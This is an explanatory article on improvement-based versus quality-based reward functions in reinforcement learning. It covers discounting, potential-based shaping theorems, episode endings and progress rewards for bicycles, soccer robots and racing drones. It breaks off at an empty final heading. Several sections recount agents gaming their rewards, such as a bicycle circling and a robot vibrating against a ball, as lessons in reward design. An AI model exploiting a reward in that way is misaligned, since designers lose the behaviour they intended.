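# Rewarding improvement or rewarding quality: relative and absolute reward functions in reinforcement learning

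## Rewards, returns and the two ways of scoring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The rule that assigns the reward is the reward function. It generally scores either how good the program's behaviour is now or how much better the behaviour is than some point of comparison, such as an earlier attempt. Both kinds of rule are used in robotics, games and the training of language models, and the choice between them can change what the program ends up doing.

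### The parts of a learning problem

The program that learns is the agent. At each step it is in some state and takes an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these parts with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, such as 65°F, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds the agent has learned that heating a cold room brings more reward than heating a warm one. How fast the room warms depends on physics, which the agent does not control.

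*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, cites the "reward hypothesis" that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. This is open to doubt as philosophy, but it is a fair description of the engineering, because the reward is the agent's only information about what its designers want.

The agent aims at more than the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Most formulations shrink each reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), for every step it lies in the future:

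G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number from 0 to 1. Murphy explains that discounting keeps the return finite when a task never ends and makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild reason to reach it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step.

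In an episodic task, such as a game of chess, each episode runs until it reaches a terminal state, and then the agent starts again. Another example is balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard test problem in which the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. A continuing task, such as regulating a room's temperature with a thermostat, has no terminal state. Its undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, so designers either set the discount factor γ below 1 or have the agent maximise its average reward per step.

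This vocabulary roughly fits language models. In Lambert's account, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The score comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an answer is. There is usually no discounting and only one step, so there is no earlier state to improve on. Rewarding improvement therefore requires either taking a baseline from elsewhere or letting the model try more than once.

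### Value, action value and advantage

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it starts there and follows its policy π:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The E stands for an average over everything left to chance. The action value is the average return if the agent starts in the state, takes one particular action, and goes back to its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

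Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average in the same state:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose that at 65°F the thermostat switches the heater on half the time, and that the return averages 8 after "on" and 4 after "off". The value of the state is then 6, so the advantage is +2 for "on" and −2 for "off". The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

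If the agent learns to always switch the heater on at 65°F, the value of that state equals the action value of "on". The advantage of "on" is then zero, even though it is still the right action. An advantage already measures improvement over the agent's current policy.

### Two writers

Two writers each revise an essay, and an examiner marks every draft out of 100. Writer A's mark rises from 40 to 70 and Writer B's from 80 to 85, so A improves more but B finishes with the higher mark.

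An absolute reward scores the quality of the current state or behaviour by itself. If q is the quality score:

absolute reward = q(now)

On this count B wins, 85 to 70. An improvement reward scores current quality minus the quality of a baseline, the baseline being whatever the current behaviour is compared with:

improvement reward = q(now) − q(baseline)

With each writer's earlier draft as the baseline, A wins, 30 to 5.

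Both answers are reasonable. A publisher who needs one essay to print should take B's. A school that wants to know whose revising worked has better reason to look at A, but it should be cautious because raw gains favour whoever starts low. B began with only 20 points left to gain, while A had 60. Both rewards also depend on the same examiner. If the marks are unreliable, the improvement reward can include errors from two marks, while the absolute reward includes the error from only one.

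The two rewards disagree here because the writers have different baselines. If writer A's first draft is fixed at 40, a revision worth 70 earns an absolute reward of 70 and an improvement reward of 30, while a revision worth 75 earns 75 and 35. Both rewards favor the better revision, because in a one-off choice, subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which is best. The rewards can disagree when the baseline differs between the options or when the agent can change it. For example, writer A could earn a larger improvement reward by handing in a worse first draft.

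Absolute and improvement rewards also differ when the agent receives them at every step. Lambert's thermostat has an absolute reward. An improvement reward for the same device might give one point for each degree the room moves closer to 70°F. Heating the room from 60°F to 65°F would earn 5 points, but holding it steady at 70°F would earn nothing, even though that is most of the thermostat's job.

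Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A reward for improving on the previous state fits this model, because the reward may depend on the states before and after a step. A reward for improving on last week's attempt fits only if the state includes last week's score.

### Where the baseline enters

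People arguing about relative and absolute rewards often confuse three operations. A designer can subtract a baseline inside the reward, a learning algorithm can subtract one when it updates the policy, and a person giving feedback can subtract one mentally before the algorithm receives any number.

A baseline included in the reward becomes part of what the agent maximises, so even a constant one may change the goal. In the pole-balancing task, the agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. Subtracting 2 from each reward makes it −1, so the agent's best policy is to drop the pole at once.

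Designers usually put comparisons into the reward for the sake of reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning towards the task's real goal. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it again and again without trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of comparison is safe. Give every state a score Φ, and add this to the task's reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

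γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. Apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, any other change to the rewards may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the task. The guarantee applies when the difference is added to the task's own reward, but not when it replaces that reward.

Subtracting a baseline in the learning update is a much milder step. Policy-gradient methods, the family that popularised reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, adjust the policy's parameters θ after each sampled action, roughly as follows:

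change in θ ∝ (G − b) × (direction that makes the action more likely)

G is the return that followed the action and b is the baseline. Suppose two equally likely actions have returns of 101 and 99. With b = 0, the algorithm strongly reinforces whichever action it samples, and a slight preference for the better one emerges only over many samples. With b = 100, it makes the better action more likely and the worse one less likely from the start. The average update is the same in both cases, because the action probabilities must sum to one and an equal push on every action therefore cancels out. Lambert notes that this holds for any baseline that depends on the state but not on the action taken. Such a baseline can reduce noise without changing the goal. A group-relative update uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline.

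People who train an agent by hand judge it against their own baselines. An editor may sincerely write "much better" on A's 70-point draft and "fine" on B's 85-point draft. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that human trainers do the same, and may praise an action when the learner has been doing badly but rebuke the same action when it has been doing well. They propose the advantage as a model of such feedback. This would also explain why praise tapers off as a learner masters a task, since the advantage of a habitual action shrinks to zero, as it did for the thermostat.

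An algorithm that treats this feedback as an ordinary reward will wrongly count "much better" as evidence that a 70-point draft beats an 85-point one. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which treating feedback as reward often produced positive cycles, which are loops of actions that return to their starting state with a net gain in reward. If the trainer has already subtracted the baseline, the feedback should replace G − b in the policy update. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) gives separate formal analyses of one learning algorithm for feedback that conveys a reward, a policy or an advantage.

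Much of the disagreement about relative rewards comes from confusing these operations. People who know that baselines cancel out of a policy gradient may conclude that baselines are harmless in general and put one in the reward. Others, remembering the soccer player, may distrust a group average that doesn't change the goal. The word "relative" adds to the confusion because it can refer to different comparisons. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) treats reliance on absolute reward values as a bottleneck for group-based training, and uses "relative" to mean how an answer compares with others in its group. An answer can beat the others in its group without improving on anything the model did before.

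### What to compare with

Which baseline to use is a separate choice from where to subtract it. Six baselines recur in research on these rewards, and Writer A's 70 points look different against each of them:

- The previous state is the situation one step earlier, so if A's latest paragraph lifted the draft from 68 to 70, it earns 2.
- The previous attempt is the last complete try at the same task, here the 40-point draft, which gives A a gain of 30.
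- A reference answer is a fixed answer to the same question, and a model essay worth 75 would put A at −5.
- A group average is the mean score of several attempts at the same task, so A would be at −8 in a class that averaged 78.
- The learner's own past record may be a running average or a personal best, and if A once wrote a 72-point essay, the new one falls 2 short.
- What would have happened anyway is the outcome without the agent's contribution, so if a spelling checker alone would have raised the draft to 55, A gets credit for 15.

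A learner can influence some of these reference points far more easily than others. Writer A controls the first draft and, over the years, the past record, but cannot influence the model essay. What would have happened anyway has a different weakness, which is that it must be estimated because nobody observes it.

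## What each kind of reward asks an agent to maximise

The simplest baseline for an improvement reward is the previous state. Let q(t) be the quality score of the agent's state after t steps. For its next step, the agent earns q(t+1) under an absolute reward and q(t+1) − q(t) under an improvement reward. Because the agent maximises its return rather than any single reward, we need to compare the two over a whole episode.

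### Sums without discounting

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and the discount factor is 1, so that a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. The improvement rewards add up to

[q(1) − q(0)] + [q(2) − q(1)] + … + [q(T) − q(T−1)] = q(T) − q(0)

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The agent cannot change q(0), so it can increase its total reward only by finishing in a better state. For a given final score, the total is the same whether quality rises steadily, jumps at the last moment, or collapses and recovers. In effect, the agent receives an absolute reward for its final state, spread over the steps. Spreading the reward is useful because the agent can learn along the way which steps helped.

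Absolute rewards add up to q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T). No terms cancel, so an agent that reaches high quality early and stays there receives a high reward at every step from then on.

Three paths that start from q = 0 show the difference. The first column gives their scores after each of three steps, and the other columns give the returns without discounting and with γ = 0.9.

| Scores | Absolute, γ = 1 | Improvement, γ = 1 | Absolute, γ = 0.9 | Improvement, γ = 0.9 |
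|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 | 27.1 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0, 0, 12 | 12 | 12 | 9.72 | 9.72 |

Without discounting, the first path earns by far the most absolute reward, while under the improvement reward the first two paths tie and the third earns the most. The improvement ranking makes sense for an essay, because nobody reads the intermediate drafts. It works poorly for a thermostat, which would earn as much for a room that stayed cold all day and warmed up in the last minute as for one that was comfortable throughout.

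The cancellation also removes some errors. If an examiner overrates the second draft by 5 marks and reuses that mark as the next baseline, the writer's reward is 5 too high in one round and 5 too low in the next. Only errors in the first and last marks affect the total reward, whereas under an absolute reward all of them do.

An agent rewarded for improvement can gain from a deliberately bad first draft only if the reward starts counting after that draft. If counting starts from the blank page, a weak first draft lowers the first reward and raises the next by the same amount, so the total stays the same.

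### What discounting changes

With γ = 0.9, the first path has the highest return under both rewards. Its gain of 10 comes on the first step and is not discounted, while the third path's gain of 12 comes two steps later and is discounted to 9.72. Discounting therefore makes the return under an improvement reward depend on the path.

In a task that never ends, one can say exactly what it rewards. Split the return into two sums:

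Σ γᵗ[q(t+1) − q(t)] = Σ γᵗq(t+1) − Σ γᵗq(t)

Here t runs from 0 upwards without end. The last sum consists of q(0) plus γ times the sum before it, because it contains the same scores shifted by one step. Substituting gives

Σ γᵗ[q(t+1) − q(t)] = −q(0) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗq(t+1)

The sum on the right is the return from the absolute reward, so in an endless discounted task, rewarding each improvement ranks all policies the same way as rewarding quality. The two returns differ only in scale and by a constant that the agent cannot affect. If each of the three paths holds its last score forever, the absolute returns are 100, 81 and 97.2, and the improvement returns are exactly a tenth of those.

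A thermostat earns no improvement reward for holding a room at 70°F, but letting the room cool would still lower its return. With γ = 0.9, a 5-degree drop loses 5 points now, and warming the room again one step later brings back only 4.5. A designer who switches between the two rewards needs to account for their difference in scale. With γ = 0.99, the incentive from the improvement reward is a hundred times weaker than from the absolute reward, so a penalty for electricity use that was minor under the absolute reward could now dominate.

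A slightly different improvement reward discounts the new score before subtracting the old one: γq(t+1) − q(t). Over an endless task its sum is

Σ γᵗ[γq(t+1) − q(t)] = −q(0)

provided the scores stay within fixed limits. Now everything after the start cancels, and the agent has no incentive of any kind. The two versions differ by (1 − γ)q(t+1) per step, which looks negligible when γ is close to 1 but is the entire objective.

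The discounted difference can reward a step that makes no progress, or even one that moves the agent away from its goal. Suppose quality is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.9, and the agent is 10 metres away. Standing still earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and backing off to 11 metres earns 0.1. Later rewards correct for this, but a learner with imperfect estimates may struggle. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that the discounted form could make the training of a simulated robot unstable. They set γ to 1 in the difference but left it at 0.99 in the learning algorithm, and acknowledged that this technically gives up the guarantee that the best policy is unchanged. By the arithmetic above, over a long run this in effect also gave the robot a hundredth of the corresponding absolute reward.

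Most training runs stop, which leaves one more term. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the sum of the discounted differences over T steps:

γᵀq(T) − q(0)

For plain differences over the same T steps, the return is

−q(0) + (1 − γ)[q(1) + γq(2) + … + γᵀ⁻¹q(T)] + γᵀq(T)

This is a blend of the absolute reward and a reward for the final state. If quality is constant and γ = 0.99, the final state accounts for more than half of the blend until about step 69, and the absolute reward accounts for more than half after that. In short episodes, the two kinds of reward can therefore rank paths differently even with discounting. For example, with γ = 0.9, a path that scores 10, 10, 0 has an absolute return of 19, while a path that scores 0, 0, 12 has 9.72. Under plain improvement rewards, the first path earns only 1.9 and ranks below the second.

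### The shaping theorem

A reward whose sum the agent cannot influence gives it nothing to maximise, but is very convenient to add to a task's reward R. The potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues adds exactly this discounted difference, with a score Φ, called the potential, in place of q. The addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

For endless tasks the sums above already prove this. Shaping changes the return of every path by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The usual proof goes through action values and gives more information. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which breaks a return into the next reward and the value of what follows:

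Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the optimal action values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, shaping changes neither the best action nor its margin over the others.

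Ng and colleagues observed that the same subtraction applies to any fixed policy, so a policy within 1 point of optimal remains within 1 point. Advantages do not change. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With that choice, the average shaped reward for an action equals its advantage under the optimal policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. An agent that looks only one step ahead would then act optimally. A designer who knew those values would not need to train anything, but a rough estimate of them can still be a good potential.

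The theorem's other half concerns necessity. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, for any bonus that is not potential-based, there is some combination of dynamics and task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. This doesn't mean that every such bonus spoils every task.

Suppose two routes lead from the same state to the same destination in the same number of steps, and a bonus adds 3 points on route A but 1 on route B. The task's own rewards could make B better by 1 point, in which case the bonus would make A better by 1. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the total it adds depends only on where and when a route begins and ends. A designer who knows that the task has no such pair of routes can use the bonus safely.

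The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Most designers know more than this. In a maze, for example, they may not know where the walls are but do know that the agent cannot teleport. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition under this kind of partial knowledge, provided that whenever two next states are possible from the same state, different actions could lead to them.

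The sufficiency half predates the 1999 paper. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. They also describe a later extension by Devlin and Kudenko to potentials that change over time, which is relevant when a learned model supplies the scores. The scores still cancel if the amount subtracted for a state is the score that state had when the agent arrived, but rescoring old states with a new model breaks the cancellation.

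### Shaping as a choice of starting guesses

If potential-based shaping leaves the goal alone, it can only affect how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what that effect amounts to for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects them after every step. The correction is a fraction of the error

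r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward just received. Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) already added to every estimate for state s. Given the same experiences, they make the same corrections throughout.

If the potential rises from 4 to 10 in one step, γ is 0.9 and the task's own reward is zero, both learners have the same error. The shaped learner's table starts at zero, so its error is just the shaping reward, 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The other learner gets no reward, but its estimates for the two states start at 4 and 10, so its error is also 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. Wiewiora's proof extends this by induction, showing that if the two tables have changed by equal amounts so far, the next errors are equal as well.

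The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Both learners will therefore behave identically under any rule that compares estimates to choose an action. Such rules include taking the action with the highest estimate, either always or with occasional random moves, and softmax, which picks actions with higher estimates more often. Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning and noted that it extends to related algorithms.

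So a potential is best thought of as a hint about which states are promising, and a bad hint can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent searching for a goal may need exponentially many steps in the size of the problem to first reach it if its initial estimates are below the true values. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment, the growth is only polynomial. The theorem guarantees the same optimal policy in both cases, but not that the agent will find it in a reasonable time.

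For the same reason, adding a constant to the potential can matter even though it doesn't change how states compare. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial action values and the task's own rewards, and that shifting the potential by a constant can improve it. Shifting the potential by k has no effect on a plain difference q(t+1) − q(t), because the constant cancels, but it adds (γ − 1)k to the discounted difference at every step.

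If the agent's states fit in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting estimates and leaving the rewards unchanged. Continuous states, such as joint angles, don't fit in a table, so shaping may still be the more practical way to supply the hint.

### Which changes preserve the optimal policy

A designer usually works on one task with one set of dynamics, and there the room for harmless changes is wider. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given environment. Pick any function Ψ to serve as the new value of each state. The new reward R₂ is acceptable if, for every action that was optimal before,

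E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s)

and if the left side is smaller than the right for every other action. How much smaller is up to the designer.

Changing the rewards in a way that preserves the optimal policy can still mislead an agent that doesn't find that policy. If an agent chooses once among three options worth 10, 9 and 0, changing the rewards to 10, 0 and 9 preserves the optimal policy, because the first option is still the best. But an agent that fails to find the first option will now choose the third, which is really worth 0. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies.

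The changes that do so are far fewer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state that two rewards rank every policy identically if and only if a combination of three operations turns one into the other:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number
- potential-based shaping
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing that action's average reward

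As an example of the last operation, an action that leads to one of two equally likely states might earn a reward of 5 in both, or 0 in one and 10 in the other.

The result applies directly to improvement rewards, because a plain difference splits into two parts:

q(t+1) − q(t) = (1 − γ)q(t+1) + [γq(t+1) − q(t)]

The first part is the absolute reward times a positive number, and the second is potential-based shaping. This is the earlier derivation in another form, and it requires the same conditions: an endless task, a discount factor below 1, and a baseline equal to the quality of the previous state. It does not show that the same conclusion holds for other baselines, such as last week's attempt or another agent's answer.

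Potential-based shaping has an advantage over the other changes on the list because it is harmless whatever the probabilities of the outcomes, and it can be done without knowing them. Moving reward between outcomes is harmless only for particular probabilities. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function that is correct up to such moves in one environment can therefore be arbitrarily wrong in another, for instance when a robot leaves its simulator.

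### When episodes end

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), where s_T is the state in which an episode stops, can change which outcome the agent prefers, because the agent's actions help determine that state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with potential zero, so the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the final state that gives no task reward.

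Grześ's remedy is to treat the potential as zero in whatever state an episode ends. The last step then cancels what the agent gained from a rising potential or lost from a falling one. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it without ending. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a program learns the potential from data, the designer must set this zero explicitly, since training won't necessarily produce it.

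Stopping after a fixed number of steps causes the same problem, even if the task has no natural end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) calls the result a bias, because the shaped return depends on the last state the agent reaches.

Some researchers accept that bias. In a task that rewards only reaching a goal, a final potential of zero gives every failed episode the same return, whether the agent stopped one step short or went in the wrong direction. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the final potential, which speeds up learning but may change the best policy.

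This disagreement is about the purpose of the differences. If they are hints added to another reward, the leftover term is an error that the designer should remove. But if the goal is improvement, the leftover term is what the designer wants to reward. Setting the final score to zero would reduce the total undiscounted improvement reward to −q(0) and leave the agent with nothing to learn.

Absolute rewards have a different problem with episode endings, which depends on where the reward scale places zero. A reward of c per step adds up to cT over T steps, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode if c is positive and by ending it sooner if c is negative, as in the pole-balancing example.

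When each draft is rewarded for its quality, the total depends on how many drafts there are and where the scale puts zero. A writer whose revisions score 70, 80 and 85 and who then stops has a total of 235, while one who submits a 50-mark draft ten times has 500. If the examiner instead subtracts 100 from every mark, the first writer's total becomes −65, and stopping after the 70-mark revision would have given a better total of −30. The essays are the same, but the first scale encourages stalling and the second encourages giving up early. Plain improvement rewards avoid both problems, because shifting every mark by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them. If both writers start from a first draft worth 40 on the original scale, the first gains 45 and the second gains 10 on either scale.

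In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward would not change which policy is optimal, because it is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), and the theorem applies. If the episode ends after T steps, the constant adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is about 6.5 for an episode of 10 steps and 8.8 for one of 20, so the agent still has an incentive to stall, though discounting weakens it.

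Added bonuses can change what an agent does, whether designers write them by hand or have a program write them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions generated by language models, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. One-off milestone bonuses cannot accumulate in this way, but they may still alter the agent's choices. An agent that loses 1 point per step and can collect 5 for touching a marker will take any detour that adds fewer than five steps, even if the marker is irrelevant to the task.

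Undiscounted improvement rewards have the opposite weakness, in that they don't depend on how long the agent takes. An agent that reaches a score of 10 after 3,000 steps earns the same total reward as one that reaches it in 3 steps. If speed matters, the designer has to add a penalty for each step or use a discount factor below 1.

### Closed loops

A careless improvement reward does the most damage when an agent can move in loops. Suppose an agent passes through states with scores 0, 3, 6 and 3 and then returns to the first. Its undiscounted improvement rewards are +3, +3, −3 and −3, which sum to zero. The rewards on any closed loop must sum to zero, because their total is q(T) − q(0) and the final score equals the starting score. Parr (2024) uses this condition in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, to introduce the shaping theorem, since an agent cannot gain from repeating a cycle that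 yields no net bonus.

With discounting, plain differences around a loop may not sum to zero. Going from 0 to 10 and back with γ = 0.9 earns 10 − 9 = 1. This comes from the small share of absolute reward that plain differences contain. The agent still has no reason to keep looping, because it would earn more by staying at 10. The discounted difference γq(t+1) − q(t) gives 9 − 9 = 0 on the same loop.

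All of this depends on subtracting the losses. Designers are often tempted to leave them out, since rewarding progress seems encouraging and punishing setbacks seems harsh. If the reward is q(t+1) − q(t) when quality rises and zero when it falls, the undiscounted total becomes

q(T) − q(0) + (the sum of all losses along the way)

The agent can now earn each lost point again. The loop through 0, 3, 6 and 3 yields 6 points per lap, so an agent that repeats it a hundred times earns 600 points with no net improvement.

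A lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrates this with a short line of states leading to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for each move, and the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, its best strategy is never to reach the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step back fixes the problem, because going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

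Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, shuttling forever from the state next to the goal is worth about 49 points, so the agent prefers to collect the 100 points at the goal. With γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 499 points, so the agent never goes to the goal. A reward that worked in early tests may fail when someone raises the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted.

Grześ writes that researchers who tried shaping before 1999 soon found that if an agent received a positive reward in some area and no penalty for leaving, it could gain more reward by returning repeatedly. A simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards its destination, but not penalised for riding away, went round in circles near its starting point. Human praise can create the same kind of loop.

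## Progress rewards in robotics and games

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, reported that their agent, which had to learn to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal, rode in circles. The lecture on the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues quotes their account, which gives the circles a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Later retellings have changed the details, and Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe small circles near the goal. The original is more instructive because it shows that the agent could gain reward for riding towards the goal without ever getting close to it.

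When the agent rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, its distance from any point outside the circle rises and falls by 40 metres on every lap. With a radius of 50 metres, the distance rises and falls by 100 metres. If the agent earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for each metre it moves away, a lap earns between 40 and 100 points. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, 10 to 25 laps earn as much as riding straight there. Subtracting 1 point for each metre the agent moves away would reduce the reward for a lap to zero, while the ride to the goal would still earn 1,000 points.

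The bicycle's reward therefore broke the condition that rewards around a closed loop must sum to zero, because the agent gained reward for moving toward the goal but lost none for moving away.

The soccer robot broke the same condition in a different way. As Forbes and colleagues retell the story from Ng and colleagues, the robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. The reward was a fixed bonus for each touch, not a measure of progress. Pulling back carried no penalty, so the robot gained one bonus every time it touched the ball and pulled away.

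One fix is to score contact with the ball as 1 and no contact as 0, and to reward the change in score. Touching the ball earns 1 and letting go earns −1, so vibrating against it earns nothing overall. But the robot also earns nothing for keeping the ball, so the incentive to do something useful with it must come from another reward.

Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, used two other safeguards when training their simulated soccer team. Their evolutionary method recombines the programs that score best, but partial credit poses the same problem as in reinforcement learning. A kick counted only if the player saw the ball roll out of kicking range, so tapping it on the spot earned nothing. They also gave lesser achievements much smaller rewards. Getting near the ball could add at most a thousandth of a point and kicking it at most a hundredth. Each goal earned a full point, up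 to ten points, so the smaller rewards hardly mattered once a team could score.

Later designs use similar proportions. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a goal a weight of 1,000 and velocity towards the ball a weight of 0.05, so the robot would have to approach the ball at one unit of speed for 20,000 steps to earn as much as it does from one goal. With small weights, a loop earns much less than scoring, but it still earns reward. Small weights therefore help only if the agent already scores sometimes, because an agent that never scores has no other reward to pursue.

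An agent cannot repeat a loop if it collects its reward only once. *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (2023) rewards a kick by

initial distance from ball to target − final distance from ball to target

and measures the final distance after the ball has slowed to less than 0.2 metres per second. A ball that starts 6 metres from the target and stops 1 metre from it earns 5, whatever route it took. This is the undiscounted sum of an improvement reward in a single payment. It works for a kick, which lasts a fraction of a second, but gives less guidance in a task with thousands of steps.

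### Racing

A race has an obvious absolute measure of success, the lap time. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) explains why it makes a poor training signal: the drone would get it too rarely to learn from it easily. The usual substitute is the distance the drone gains towards the next gate. *Dream to Fly* (2025) gives a typical formula for each step:

reward = |g − p(t−1)| − |g − p(t)| − 0.01|ω|

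Here g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position, and ω is its rate of rotation, so the last term discourages spinning. Passing a gate replaces this reward with 10, and a collision replaces it with −4. *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) also bases its reward on progress, gates and collisions, using a small course with four gates.

Between two gates, this reward simply measures improvement, so a drone that flies 3 metres forward and 3 metres back earns no net reward. Over a whole lap, however, the drone returns to its starting point with a net gain, so the lap is a positive cycle. Such a cycle would be a fault in a task with a destination, but it is acceptable in racing because the drone is supposed to fly laps.

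The formula allows this because it measures both positions against the same gate. If the designer instead scored each state by minus the distance to the current gate, and the gates were 10 metres apart, the score would drop from about 0 to −10 when the drone passed a gate and its target changed. An ordinary difference between successive scores would include that drop and cancel everything the drone had just earned. Leaving out the drop is safe because the drone must pass the gates in order, and flying back through an old gate earns no second bonus.

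The drone's score depends on both its position and how much of the course it has completed. Ng and colleagues used a similar design in a grid world where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The state included the flags already collected, and the potential function used their number to estimate how many steps remained. Forbes and colleagues report that this kind of shaping made the agent learn faster.

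Progress rewards encourage a drone to fly fast mainly because there is always another gate to reach. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a drone that crosses a single 10-metre gap at 1 metre per step has a discounted progress return of about 9.6, and one that flies at half that speed has about 9.1. On an endless course, the returns are about 100 and 50. Distance gained per step is speed towards the gate, so the same reward is relative if the designer treats position as the score and absolute if the designer treats speed as the score.

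Designers also have to decide how to measure distance. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes its method from car racing, where designers had rewarded progress along the centre line of the track. It draws a straight line from the previous gate g₁ to the next gate g₂ and projects the drone's position p onto it:

s(p) = (p − g₁) · (g₂ − g₁) / |g₂ − g₁|

The progress reward is the increase in s, the drone's position projected onto the line between gates. If the gates are 10 metres apart and the drone is 6 metres along the line but 3 metres to one side, it has made 6 metres of progress. Its straight-line distance to the next gate has fallen from 10 metres to 5, so measuring progress by that distance would give only 5 metres. Projection ignores how far the drone strays to the side, and the 2021 design adds a separate safety reward for passing close to the centre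 of each gate.

Under either measure, the drone is free to choose its route. *SkyDreamer* (2025) points out that any path to the next gate accumulates the same progress reward, which leaves the drone to find the fastest one. For the same reason, progress rewards punish crashes only lightly. With the numbers in *Dream to Fly*, a drone that gains 9 metres and then hits the gate is still 5 points ahead of one that hovers at the start. It loses more by missing all the later gates. *SkyDreamer* found that this loss was enough to discourage crashes, and that collision penalties hindered learning without any benefit.

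### Robots that earn both

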